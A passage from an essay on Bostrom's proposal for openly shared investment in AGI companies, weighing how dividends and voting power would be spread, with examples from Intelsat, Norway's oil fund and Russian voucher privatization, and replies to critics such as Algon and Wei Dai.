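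This is a good argument against an American project that shares nothing, but a weaker one against a joint project that shares its profits. If each government divided its dividends equally among its people, the coefficient for the Intelsat shares would be between 0.8 and 0.9, even if investors held the 23 percent for sale as unequally as people hold stocks today. The coefficient is also a poor guide to how the poorest would fare. Someone without savings would get about $14 a year from the Intelsat shares, but no dividends from either AGI Corp or an American project.

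Governments and charities could buy shares in AI companies for people who cannot afford them, and countries could tax the companies' profits and spend the money on their citizens. Norway shows that public ownership can work. Its government invested its oil income abroad and now owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares on behalf of fewer than 6 million people. But Norway had oil money to invest, while many poor countries are struggling to pay their debts and would need free shares or outside funding.

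People given shares for free might not keep them. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many poor people sold theirs for very little, and a small group of businessmen ended up with much of the country's industry. A public fund that could pay out dividends but not sell its shares would avoid this, although its managers would have a great deal of power.

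Owning shares also doesn't guarantee a say in what the company does. In Bostrom's example, which uses made-up numbers, ordinary shares carry one vote each and shares in a special class carry 1,000 each. Founders with only about 0.1 percent of all the shares could then hold half the votes. Companies have often used such special shares to keep founders in control. Bostrom wants votes as well as profits to be widely spread.

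Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, summarizes other criticisms, including that the United States might not keep its promise to respect foreign investors once AGI became important to its security. Bostrom answers that strong demand for American bonds shows that investors still trust the country's financial commitments. That trust is meaningful, but the government would be much more tempted to seize the most powerful technology in the world than to default on a bond.

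Another critic, Wei Dai, objects that open investment would reward company leaders and early investors for making a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replies that it may be wrong to punish people afterwards for following the incentives that existed at the time. He thinks moral praise and blame are better tools, but would accept higher taxes if they stayed well below 100 percent. Governments could avoid retroactive punishment by announcing a windfall tax before the profits arrive. They could use the revenue to buy shares for countries that have none.
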